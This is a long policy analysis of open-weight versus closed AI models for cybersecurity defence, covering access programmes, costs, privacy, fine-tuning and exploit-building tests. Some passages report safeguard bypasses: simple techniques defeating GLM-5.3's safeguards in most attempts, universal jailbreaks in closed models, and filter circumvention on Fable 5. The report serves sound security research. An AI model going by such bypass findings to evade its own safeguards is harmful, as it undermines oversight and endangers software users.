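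Cost has become less of an obstacle, at least in the United States. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, giving priority to water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It will also train an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares threat information among thousands of US public organisations.

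### What defenders found, and how much they fixed

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June, by Anthropic's own count. Aspen Digital notes that Anthropic didn't release the raw data, so outsiders can't check the severity ratings. A scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives a better idea of what happens after someone finds a flaw. The table sets it beside two other programmes:

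| Programme and date of count | Flaws found | Later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing's open-source scan, 22 May | 23,019, of which 1,587 confirmed as high or critical | About 530 reported to maintainers, 75 patched |
| Z.ai's GLM programme, 14 August | 2,436 in 269 projects | 53 publicly disclosed |
| OpenAI and Trail of Bits' Patch the Planet, 25 October | 1,995 in 68 projects | 679 patches written, 466 accepted |

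Only 14% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers had a patch by 22 May. Some of the reports were probably only days or weeks old, so that share was likely to rise. But several maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't design fixes fast enough.

Aspen Digital says defenders are now limited by how quickly people can check the findings, how much time maintainers have and how quickly users install patches. It cites data showing that attackers begin exploiting a newly disclosed flaw within a day on average. The median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 to 43 days. Anthropic also says the bottleneck has moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws.

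Z.ai published its figures when it launched GLM-5.3. It said that experts had reviewed the findings and removed duplicates, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. That report describes 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high severity, while Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes more than 1,000 as high or critical. If the first description is right, the number of high or critical flaws may be well below 1,000. Axios also credits the discoveries to Z.ai's GLM models in general, so GLM-5.3 may not have made all of them.

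We can't use these totals to rank the open model against the closed ones, because Z.ai and Anthropic each counted their own successes and searched different projects. Z.ai's total of 53 public disclosures is also not a count of fixed flaws, since the company was still notifying the affected projects and keeping most of the flaws secret.

Z.ai also offered to scan maintainers' open repositories with a GLM model. It could make the same offer with a closed model, and OpenAI had already provided free scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects by April. So the benefit maintainers get from Z.ai's scanning doesn't come from open weights, unless openness is why somebody offers the service. Open weights would let maintainers run the scan without asking Z.ai, and repeat it after every change.

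In Patch the Planet, experts reproduce each finding, remove duplicates and test the patches before maintainers decide whether to accept them. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that 1,316 of the 1,995 findings still had no patch. Maintainers had accepted more than two thirds of the existing patches. In this programme, at least, the worst delay came before maintainers had a patch to review. A better model might shorten that delay by writing more patches, but experts would still have to test them.

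Patches can also break things. Trail of Bits, the security firm that runs the project with OpenAI, examined more than 130 of the project's accepted changes and found 21 regressions, in which something that had worked before stopped working. By the firm's own assessment, 16 affected how the software functioned and none weakened a security protection. Such a record gives a hospital good reason to test each update before installing it, and the flaw stays unpatched during testing.

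European agencies have had encouraging results on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a joint report by the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, and CERT-EU, which responds to attacks on EU institutions. The two agencies reviewed 27 software projects with frontier models from OpenAI and others. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and found that 95% were genuine. This is better evidence than an AI developer's total because the maintainers had no reason to exaggerate, though it doesn't cover findings not yet assessed.

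Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software on MikroTik's network routers. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had seen. The team's researchers directed the work and tested every finding on real systems. An organisation without such people could get a long list of unconfirmed warnings from the same model. Aspen Digital therefore wants the US government to pair any distribution of AI tools with training and help in checking the results.

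### The suspension of June 2026

Defenders who pass the vetting can still lose access later. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic announced Fable 5, the US Commerce Department placed export restrictions on that model and on Mythos 5 because Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's filters.

South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes Washington's decision as a block on foreign access, but Anthropic described it as a directive to suspend all access. The suspension was global, so Americans lost the models too. Defenders whom Anthropic had already vetted for Mythos 5 also lost access, though they had done nothing wrong.

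The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. General customers got Fable 5 back with the stricter filter.

The June restrictions covered only Anthropic's two newest models, so defenders could still use other closed models, including its Opus 4.8. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days into the suspension, but Opus 4.8 scored higher in all four of the CAISI tests compared earlier. Most defenders who lost access to Fable 5 would therefore have done better to switch to another closed model than to GLM-5.2, provided the closed model accepted their requests.

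No government could take GLM-5.2 away from someone who had downloaded it. This advantage matters more if suspensions become common, and there are signs that they might. In late June OpenAI reportedly agreed with the Trump administration to limit the release of GPT-5.6 until government testers had cleared it. On 23 July members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model that could cause catastrophic harm. A similar bill would let the Commerce Secretary restrict models that pose an imminent risk.

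Aspen Digital says organisations now have to plan for losing access to a frontier model, whether the government or the supplier cuts them off. A local open-weight model, which Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare, is an obvious backup. It can be less capable than a frontier model as long as it can handle urgent work.

### Defenders outside the United States

Organisations outside the US had to wait for access to Mythos. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India, adds 15 other countries* (2026) describes the first 50 partners as US companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Organisations in more than 15 countries joined in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that these countries included Australia, Canada, France and Germany, and that NATO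 and ENISA also had access.

Ten days into the June suspension, OpenAI said it had partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). By November, OpenAI was supplying cyber models to NATO's communications agency, ENISA, the French, German and Polish cyber agencies, and a Ukrainian ministry. NATO was using up to 300 billion tokens a month.

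Many American allies can get closed frontier models, contrary to the claim that foreign governments can't. But OpenAI's seven partner countries are all allies. A government on bad terms with Washington has much less reason to expect an invitation, as does a bank whose government later falls out with Washington. OpenAI also directed its $1 billion commitment to the United States first, with partner countries to follow.

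Having several suppliers gives defenders some protection. If the Financial Times was right about Mythos, ENISA has had models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and could use one if it lost access to the other. But both companies are American, so a single US government decision could affect both. Baker said OpenAI didn't believe it should be the only one to determine who gets its tools, and that it would take some guidance from the White House on how AI companies should contribute. Taking that guidance may be reasonable for an American company, but it won't reassure a foreign bank that worries about depending on the American government.

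A country can avoid this dependence by building its own model, as Switzerland did with Apertus. The model's security lead, Andrei Kucharavy, told Swissinfo that Apertus can identify vulnerabilities, suggest patches and read attack logs to reconstruct an incident, but that it was not designed for cybersecurity and has considerable limitations. Swiss defenders can count on having Apertus in any crisis, though it may miss vulnerabilities that Mythos would find.

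They could also run someone else's open-weight model on Swiss machines, which would put it beyond the reach of an American export order without the expense of training one. But they would still have to trust a model they hadn't trained. Aspen Digital counted six Chinese models among the seven best open ones in early July, and mentioned concerns about their supply chain, censorship and counterintelligence risks.

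Maxime Stauffer, who directs the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva, thinks open models are largely beneficial for now. He told Swissinfo that their risks could outweigh the benefits, especially if AI companies further restrict their frontier systems, because open models would then fill the gap. If he is right, people who fear open weights have a strong reason to want closed models to reach foreign defenders quickly.

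### Whether access can widen quickly enough

The critics' best answer to all these failures is that developers can fix them, perhaps before open models catch up. OpenAI argues for speed in its policy blueprint of 21 October 2026, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls the present head start a "defender's window".

OpenAI urges AI companies and governments to use that period to give defenders access to advanced AI. It doesn't claim that access alone will be enough, and it also wants them to address much older problems, including insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. It wants governments to require developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control.

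Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and opened Mythos models to applications from individual defenders on 6 October, six months later. Open models have trailed closed ones by about four to seven months in cyber work. At that pace, a developer opens a capability to ordinary defenders at about the time anyone can download an open model with similar capability.

Whether most defenders could download a model about as capable as Mythos Preview before they could apply for Mythos depends on how far GLM-5.3 lagged the closed frontier. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and gave selected partners early access to its most sensitive functions, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. It released the weights two weeks later, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag would put GLM-5.3 level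 with the closed frontier of about April, when Mythos Preview appeared. In that case, most defenders could download roughly that level of ability five weeks before they could apply for Mythos. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos Preview, in which case most defenders could apply for Mythos before they could download a model that matched it.

Anthropic was ahead on either estimate for scanning code, because its Enterprise customers could use Mythos 5 from 21 August, about a week before Z.ai released the weights. In October individual defenders could apply for access to Mythos 5.1, a newer model than Mythos Preview. OpenAI had been admitting individuals to its scheme since February, though admission can be of little use for advanced work, as the 2% figure for Daybreak Blue shows.

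Developers also start the process again with each more dangerous model. By the time Anthropic had opened Mythos to ordinary defenders, OpenAI was a month away from releasing GPT-6 Cyber to a small group. A developer can therefore widen access every month and still leave most defenders a generation behind. The case against open weights depends on whether the closed model defenders can use is better than the open one they can download. For exploit work under Daybreak Blue, the closed model often won't be better, because it will refuse the request.

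A Lawfare column urged governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a Mythos 5-level model on a desktop computer. In that world, faster vetting would give defenders a few months at most, and what they repaired in that time would matter more than how many of them had accounts. OpenAI wants recipients to use its subsidised access within six months, by about March 2027. Counting the flaws that water utilities and local governments have fixed by then would be a fair test of OpenAI's argument.

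## Cost, privacy and customisation: measurements and surveys

A defender who has passed vetting and never gets a refusal may still want an open-weight model because it costs less, lets them keep sensitive data on site or is easier to adapt. The formula for the benefit of open weights does not include these reasons.

### The price of the same job

AISI's July study compared prices as well as capabilities. It calculated the cost per task using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

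| Work | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |
| A 100-million-token attack on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |

GLM-5.2 cost 40% as much per task as the closed model it matched, and V4-Pro cost about 2% as much. The saving depends heavily on which open model a defender picks.

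AISI used the model developers' list prices but ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have been different. List prices also overstate what some defenders pay for closed models. A water utility that gets a share of OpenAI's $1 billion in subsidised access may pay less for a closed model than for an open one.

Because AISI compared only tasks that both models always solve, its figures leave out the cost of failure. If an attempt costs *c*, a person spends *h* checking it, and the model succeeds with probability *p*, then the average cost of one success is

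$$\frac{c + h}{p}$$

If the closed model always succeeds and checking is free, GLM-5.2 is cheaper than Opus 4.6 when it succeeds in more than 40% of attempts, and V4-Pro is cheaper than Opus 4.5 even if it succeeds in only one attempt in 40. If checking each attempt instead takes $10 of an analyst's time, GLM-5.2 has to succeed 64% of the time to be cheaper, and V4-Pro 46%.

The price of a token is an even poorer guide. Marchandon reports in *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* that the consulting firm Capgemini found open-weight tokens were on average 87% cheaper than closed ones. Yet in Kassianik and colleagues' investigation test, DeepSeek V4 Flash made so many more searches than Opus 4.8 that it cost more, and it also did worse.

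### When a private server pays

AISI's prices are for models that somebody else hosts, but a defender who wants to run GLM-5.2 privately needs a server. vLLM's *GLM-5.2*, a guide to running the model with the vLLM software, recommends eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. The model's weights fill about two thirds of the combined memory, and the text it is working on needs much of the rest.

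Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) gives the company's own rental price as $4.59 per chip per hour, or $36.72 for all eight, and says the largest cloud companies charge more than twice as much. Jarvislabs' *H200 Price Guide* (2025) put the purchase price at $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, so eight would cost $240,000 to $320,000, not including the rest of the server.

Take an invented security team that gives a model 200 jobs a month, each costing as much as the average AISI task. If the team runs its own server, assume that it also spends $4,000 a month on an engineer's time. If it buys the server, assume $35,000 per chip spread over three years, plus $3,000 a month for the other parts, power and space. Self-hosting then starts to pay at

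$$V^* = \frac{F}{c}$$

jobs a month, where *F* is the fixed monthly cost and *c* is the price of one job on a hosted model.

| Way of getting a model | Monthly cost for 200 jobs | Jobs a month to match hosted Opus 4.6 | Jobs a month to match hosted GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted Opus 4.6 | $3,034 | – | – |
| Hosted GLM-5.2 | $1,224 | – | – |
| Own GLM-5.2, server rented for 176 working hours | $10,463 | 690 | 1,710 |
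| Own GLM-5.2, server bought | $14,778 | 974 | 2,415 |
| Own GLM-5.2, server rented round the clock | $30,806 | 2,031 | 5,034 |

This team would save 60% by moving from Opus 4.6 to a hosted GLM-5.2, but would more than triple its bill by running GLM-5.2 itself. Its own server would be cheaper than Opus 4.6 only if it ran at least 690 jobs a month, and cheaper than the hosted GLM-5.2 only if it ran at least 1,710. The round-the-clock figures roughly double at about $10 per chip-hour, the price Jarvislabs gives for the largest clouds.

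The table assumes one server can handle the workload, but whether it can depends on how long the jobs are. vLLM's guide reports more than 70 tokens per second for a single request on eight of the related H20 chips, but we can't infer much from that about a server handling dozens of requests at once. Nvidia's instructions for larger installations of GLM-5.2 specify 16 to 24 chips, which would double or triple the hardware cost.

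Very large users might still save money by running a model themselves. NATO's 300 billion tokens a month would cost about $138,000 on hosted GLM-5.2 at AISI's rate for long runs, enough to rent five such servers round the clock. A small organisation could instead run a smaller model such as Qwen3.8-27B, which did nearly as well as the best models at writing detection rules. It fits easily on one H200 chip, which costs about $800 a month to rent during working hours.

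Renting also looks affordable in an emergency. Three days on an eight-chip server would cost about $2,600, a small part of what a serious break-in costs. But a server may be hard to find. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand chips of every type were sold out in early 2026, and that the price of a one-year rental of the older H100 rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. Jarvislabs warns that chips listed as available often have a waiting list, so a defender who uses an open-weight model to avoid waiting for trusted access to a closed model may still have to wait for hardware.

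For most small teams, the cheapest way to use a large open model is to buy it as a service. They lose the privacy advantage of running the model themselves, but they can choose a host they trust in their own country and switch hosts without changing models.

### Which data has to stay inside

The logs of a break-in often contain working passwords and access tokens, and sending the logs to a model provider creates another copy that someone could steal. To cancel or remove the credentials first, investigators must know which ones are there, and Hugging Face needed a model's help to find most of them.

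Some evidence belongs to a client or may end up in court, where the investigator may have to show who has had access to it. Source code raises a similar problem. Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) write in *Antares* that companies' security policies often forbid sending code to outside services. They work at Cisco on small models for local use, so they have an interest in making this argument, but it is hardly controversial. Classified networks and some industrial control systems have no internet connection, so defenders cannot use a hosted service there under any contract.

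Suppliers of closed models can meet part of this need:

| Option | Where the data goes | Works offline? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed service with a no-retention contract | To the provider, which promises to delete it | No |
| Closed service with regional hosting | To the provider's servers in a chosen region | No |
| Closed model installed on the customer's premises | Nowhere, if the system is fully disconnected | Yes, if the supplier allows it |
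| Open model through a hosting company | To the hosting company | No |
| Open model on a rented server | To a cloud company's machine that the customer controls | No |
| Open model on the customer's own server | Nowhere | Yes |

Under a no-retention contract, the provider deletes the data after answering. This gives a thief less time to steal the data from the provider, but the customer has to trust that the provider deletes it. Such a contract is also hard to reconcile with the data-retention terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's trusted access schemes, so a defender may have to choose between a closed service that retains no data and a closed model that accepts the request.

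Regional hosting can satisfy a law that requires data to stay in the country. It offers less protection to a bank worried about foreign governments obtaining its data, because American authorities can legally order an American company to hand over data stored in Frankfurt.

Installing a closed model on the customer's premises could solve the whole problem. In 2025 Google announced that customers could run its Gemini models on servers in their own data centres, including ones with no internet connection, so open weights are not the only option for a disconnected network. But the customer needs much the same kind of hardware as for a large open model, and can use only what the supplier agrees to install. A developer also can't easily monitor a model on a disconnected network. I expect developers to be most reluctant to install their strongest cyber models this way, except for governments and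 a few very large companies.

Privacy may give a national security agency a reason to negotiate with a closed developer, but a small firm of investigators with a client's passwords in its logs can probably run only an open model on its own machine.

Keeping data in-house doesn't make it safe. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, says in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that whoever deploys a model has to secure the whole system around it. A local server holding unredacted evidence is a good target for an intruder who is still in the network.

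### Training a model for one security job

Customisation has the clearest measured results. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B is an open model built by further training an existing one on security material. A later version was also trained to reason through problems in steps. According to Vijay and colleagues, such models are good at classifying and analysing vulnerabilities but can't explore a codebase to find them.

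Cisco built Antares for that second job. Its three models are based on IBM's open Granite models and have 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The largest has about 0.4% as many parameters as GLM-5.2.

In training, the models first learned to imitate worked examples, of which about 72% were security reasoning, 15% were searches through codebases, and the rest were general research. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, wrote the reasoning examples. The models then practised on real projects with known flaws. A program scored each attempt, mainly by comparing the files the model named with those that contained the flaw.

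The second stage used a method called group relative policy optimisation. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training shifts it toward the attempts that did better than the group's average. In the standard version, an attempt with reward *r* gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where *r̄* is the average reward in the group and *s* is its standard deviation. Nobody has to write out a perfect search for the model to copy, as long as a program can recognise a good result.

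Vijay and colleagues tested the models on 500 tasks from 290 real projects. Each model was given a general description of a type of flaw, could use up to 15 read-only commands, and had to name the files containing the flaw. The F1 scores again combine precision and recall, here for files.

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Granite models before the extra training | near 0 |
| Antares, 350 million parameters | 0.135 |
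| GLM-5.2 | 0.186 |
| Antares, 1 billion | 0.209 |
| Antares, 3 billion | 0.223 |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 0.229 |

All 500 tasks took about 15 minutes on a single H100 chip. Vijay and colleagues put the cost at under a dollar, compared with more than $100 through a frontier model's service. A maintainer could afford to repeat such a search after every change to the code.

This is an impressive result for a model that can run on a laptop, but some of the gain comes from learning to use the search tools rather than from knowing more about security. The Granite models scored near zero partly because they couldn't operate those tools properly. The best Antares model found only 22% of the vulnerable files in an average task. Vijay and colleagues tested only projects that contained a known flaw, and didn't run the benchmark's patched projects, in which the right answer is that there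 is nothing to find. We therefore don't know how many false alarms a maintainer with sound code would get.

The 15-command limit may also have lowered the scores of some larger models. GPT-5 scored 0.048, half the score of the smaller GPT-5 Mini, which is hard to explain if the test measures only security skill. Cisco has released only the two smaller Antares models, so the best one that defenders can download scored 0.209.

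Antares is good evidence that defenders benefit from having some open-weight models, but little evidence that they need open-weight frontier models, because neither Granite nor GPT-OSS-120B was a frontier model.

### What a fine-tuning service can't do

Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, or in some services a program that scores answers, and the developer trains a private version of the model and charges the customer to use it. This may be enough to teach the model the layout of a company's logs or the company's preferred format for alarm rules. Developers also adapt models themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber.

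In principle, a closed service could offer much of the training that produced Antares. But the customer couldn't download the trained model and run it on a disconnected network. The developer also chooses which models customers can train, can reject their data, and can retire the base model along with every customer's version of it.

Some training methods need direct access to the model's internals. In the first stage of training, Vijay and colleagues added an objective that acts on the numbers a model computes as it reads. It trains the model to form similar representations of things with the same function, such as file listings from two different projects. At all three model sizes, this gave a better starting point for the second stage than plain imitation or training the model to predict the exact text of the listings. A service that only accepts training examples can't offer this method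 unless its developer builds it in.

People with the weights can also compress a model. Z.ai didn't have to make or approve the compressed version of GLM-5.2 described in *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8*, which needs 368 gigabytes of memory for its weights instead of 755. Its makers measured no loss of quality in their own tests. On an eight-chip server, it can handle GLM-5.2's full million tokens of text at once, about twice as much as the usual version can on the same machine. An investigator could use it to analyse much longer logs.

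Amodei accepts part of this case. In his reply to the July letter, he agreed that open weights give customers greater control.

### Research on internals and safeguards

Researchers who have the weights can record a model's internal values as it answers, alter them and see how the answer changes. AISI says some safety research requires access to the weights, including some of its own Model Transparency team's work. This research is a defensive use of open models, but it benefits a hospital only indirectly, if at all.

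AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) quotes the July letter's broader claim that open weights let "a broad community of researchers and developers" examine models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards. Amodei, replying for Anthropic, doubted that this is necessarily true.

People can look for weaknesses in a model without having its weights. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. xAI and Google can fix the problem for every user, which Z.ai couldn't do for GLM-5.2.

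Openness helps people who want to build or install protections. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size. A hospital could run it locally to check what goes into and comes out of another model, without sending patient data elsewhere.

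However, a criminal with a private copy of GLM-5.2 won't install Shieldstral. As the letter says, openness can make safeguards easier to develop, but people may not use them, and Amodei is mostly worried about those who won't. Developers of closed models could also let selected researchers study their models' internals, though those researchers might later lose access. Much of this research can use existing open models. A new open frontier release would help if safeguards that work on older models stopped working on stronger ones, which seems plausible enough to be worth testing.

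### What the surveys asked

Capgemini surveyed 500 executives in ten countries, at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, and published the results in November 2026. Nearly six in ten planned to increase their use of cheaper open-weight models over the next year. Half said they would keep closed models for tasks complex enough to justify the extra cost.

Cost seems to be a large part of the reason. Marchandon reports that 59% of the executives said their AI spending was significantly over budget, by 24% on average, and that 53% were worried about AI costs, up from 45% a year earlier. Anthropic warned investors that customers might move to cheaper models, including open-weight ones.

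A year earlier, three quarters of the 1,607 executives in a Capgemini survey preferred proprietary models, according to Computer Weekly's *Execs shy away from open models and open source AI*. The two surveys asked different questions, so we can't conclude that most executives changed their minds. An executive can prefer closed models and still plan to use more open ones, especially if the company uses hardly any now.

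In a third Capgemini survey, of 1,505 executives at large organisations, more than half of the organisations prioritised data sovereignty. Capgemini's *In a shift from AI hype to AI realism, organizations are increasing* (2026) describes this as keeping sensitive or regulated data under the organisation's control. Some executives may have meant a server in their own building, while others may have accepted a closed service in the right country.

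Records of actual use show a similar price gap. In September 2026, open models handled 72% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, but accounted for only 27% of the spending. If traffic means tokens, an open token on OpenRouter cost about 86% less than a closed one, close to Capgemini's 87%. However, OpenRouter's customers shop around among models, and its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

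Individual companies have also reported large savings. According to Cybernews, the digital bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models. The software company SAP replaced expensive models in some products, including its internal consulting assistant.

None of this shows that defenders need open weights. Capgemini asked executives of very large companies about AI in general and didn't single out security teams. Its revenue threshold excluded volunteer maintainers and small hospitals. An executive who wants a cheaper way to draft customer emails and an incident responder who can't send a client's passwords to another company could both say they plan to use more open-weight models. These limits matter more than the survey's size, since a random sample of 500 executives would have a sampling error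 of only about four percentage points either way.

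## What open release gives attackers: tests and incident records

Many defenders have good reasons to want open weights, but a release may still help attackers more. Critics say it mainly helps people who couldn't get legitimate access to a comparable model. In July 2026, supporters could easily answer this objection for the most dangerous work. Semgrep's Drew Dennison told SC Media that the real strength of Mythos was turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit, and that no open-weight model was close to it. This was before Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August.

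### GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview

Axios reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. In September, Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview on tests including ExploitBench, the Chrome benchmark that CAISI had also used. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

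Anthropic also ran a harder test of its own, in which the model has to make a program run whatever instructions the attacker chooses. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded in none, as did the older GLM-5.2.

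These zeros weaken the argument that a new open model adds little because attackers already have the previous one. GLM-5.3 gave both attackers and defenders an ability to build difficult exploits that they couldn't download before. A maintainer who wants to know whether a reported flaw is exploitable can now use a model that can sometimes prove that it is.

Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws in software. In one session, the model worked for about a day with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40. These sessions don't show what an unskilled criminal could do, because an hour of an expert's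 attention is more useful than an hour of a beginner's. The first session was also good defensive work, because the researchers reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers.

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. They judged that the weak safeguards give malicious actors significantly more capabilities, and that the same capabilities can benefit defenders.

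Anthropic sells closed models and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it gains if customers see open models as dangerous. But its results broadly match those of CAISI, which has no models to sell. Tom's Hardware also objects that a modified private copy needs an enormous amount of computing power. That would stop someone with only a laptop, but probably not an organised gang. GLM-5.3 shares its base model with GLM-5.2, and if it needs the same eight-chip server, renting one costs about $880 a day at the price Jarvislabs gives.

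### Attacks built from published fixes

Attackers can sometimes learn where a flaw is from its fix. Firefox's developers work in public, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive it. This period is called the patch gap. Few attackers could use it, because building an exploit from a fix used to take scarce expertise or special access to a frontier model.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 by imitating an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each Firefox version, the model got only the information that was public when that version came out. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt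 took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computation.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline environment, or at least about $17,000 for each of the six versions. A gang that extorts millions could afford that, but most amateurs couldn't unless somebody published a ready-made setup.

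The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also needed more than the published fixes. To get past the browser's several layers of protection, the model combined a flaw from the patch gap with a separate, unpublished one. Epoch told Mozilla, which fixed the unpublished flaw in the 27 October release, and this should make similar attacks harder. Similar attempts on Chrome failed, although Epoch spent around another $100,000 on them. Ament and colleagues don't regard that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from attacks by a stronger open model or one given better instructions, and they make no claim about whether open models favour attack or defence overall.

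None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for the experiment, including Z.ai, blocked the work. Epoch had presented the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. So an attacker may not need a private copy of an open model if the companies hosting it don't block the attack.

Closed models could already do this. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. We can't compare these success rates with Epoch's because the tasks and goals differed. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, while anyone can use GLM-5.3, so the critics are right here that open release gave attackers an ability that closed access had mostly kept from them.

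How long a user is exposed depends on three delays. Let *g* be the days from the fix becoming public to the update's release, *d* the days the user then takes to install it, and *e* the days an attacker needs to build an exploit. The user is exposed for

$$E = \max(0,\; g + d - e)$$

days. The numbers below are invented, except that an *e* of half a day matches Epoch's fastest attempt.

| Case | Home user who updates in 1 day | Hospital that updates in 30 days |
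|---|---|---|
| Fix public for 5 days, exploit takes 2 days | 4 days | 33 days |
| Exploit takes half a day | 5.5 days | 34.5 days |
| Fix public for only 1 day, exploit takes 2 days | 0 days | 29 days |

Faster releases could completely protect the home user but would barely help the hospital, which needs a quicker way to test and install updates. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, and Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough. They suggest that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them, move them from test versions to regular releases sooner, and avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Secrecy helps only until the update ships, because Anthropic's Windows results suggest that a capable model can then work back from the finished program to find the flaw.

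The experiment also weakens the case for the critics' own remedy, a head start for vetted defenders. Suppose a Glasswing partner finds a flaw GLM-5.3 would have missed. Once the maintainers publish the fix, GLM-5.3 only has to understand it. The head start on that flaw then ends within a day or two, no matter how much worse the open model is at finding flaws unaided. Fixing the flaw still helps, since somebody else might have found and exploited it, but the benefit goes to users who install the update quickly.

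### What "Black October" consisted of

Security professionals called a run of bad news in October 2026 "Black October." The news included both flaws that defenders disclosed and attacks that criminals carried out. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) warns that a disclosed flaw doesn't necessarily mean an attack has taken place, and that a rising count of flaws doesn't show an equal rise in successful attacks.

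| Event | Kind | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weak keys in certificates that identify websites | Flaw | Possibly found it |
| Two flaws in PHP | Flaws, followed by attempted attacks | OpenAI and Google models found them |
| Flaws in GitLab and Java | Flaws | Probably found them |
| Break-ins at more than 100 companies | Attack | AI agents did the hacking |
| ARTEX campaign against hundreds of organisations | Attack | An AI tool automated it |
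| Campaign against 400 Latin American financial institutions | Attack | Anthropic, Moonshot and SpaceXSI models helped |
| Disruption of refrigeration in French supermarkets | Attack | Suspected, not confirmed |

The PHP flaws caused the most alarm. PHP is a programming language that runs on roughly 70% of websites, and the flaws could let a stranger take control of a server. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that people had suggested such an attack as early as 2004, but that nobody could make one work. Two groups of defenders now succeeded, the firm Calif with OpenAI's models as part of Patch the Planet, and Google's security company Wiz with in-house models. Both reported the flaws privately to the PHP Foundation.

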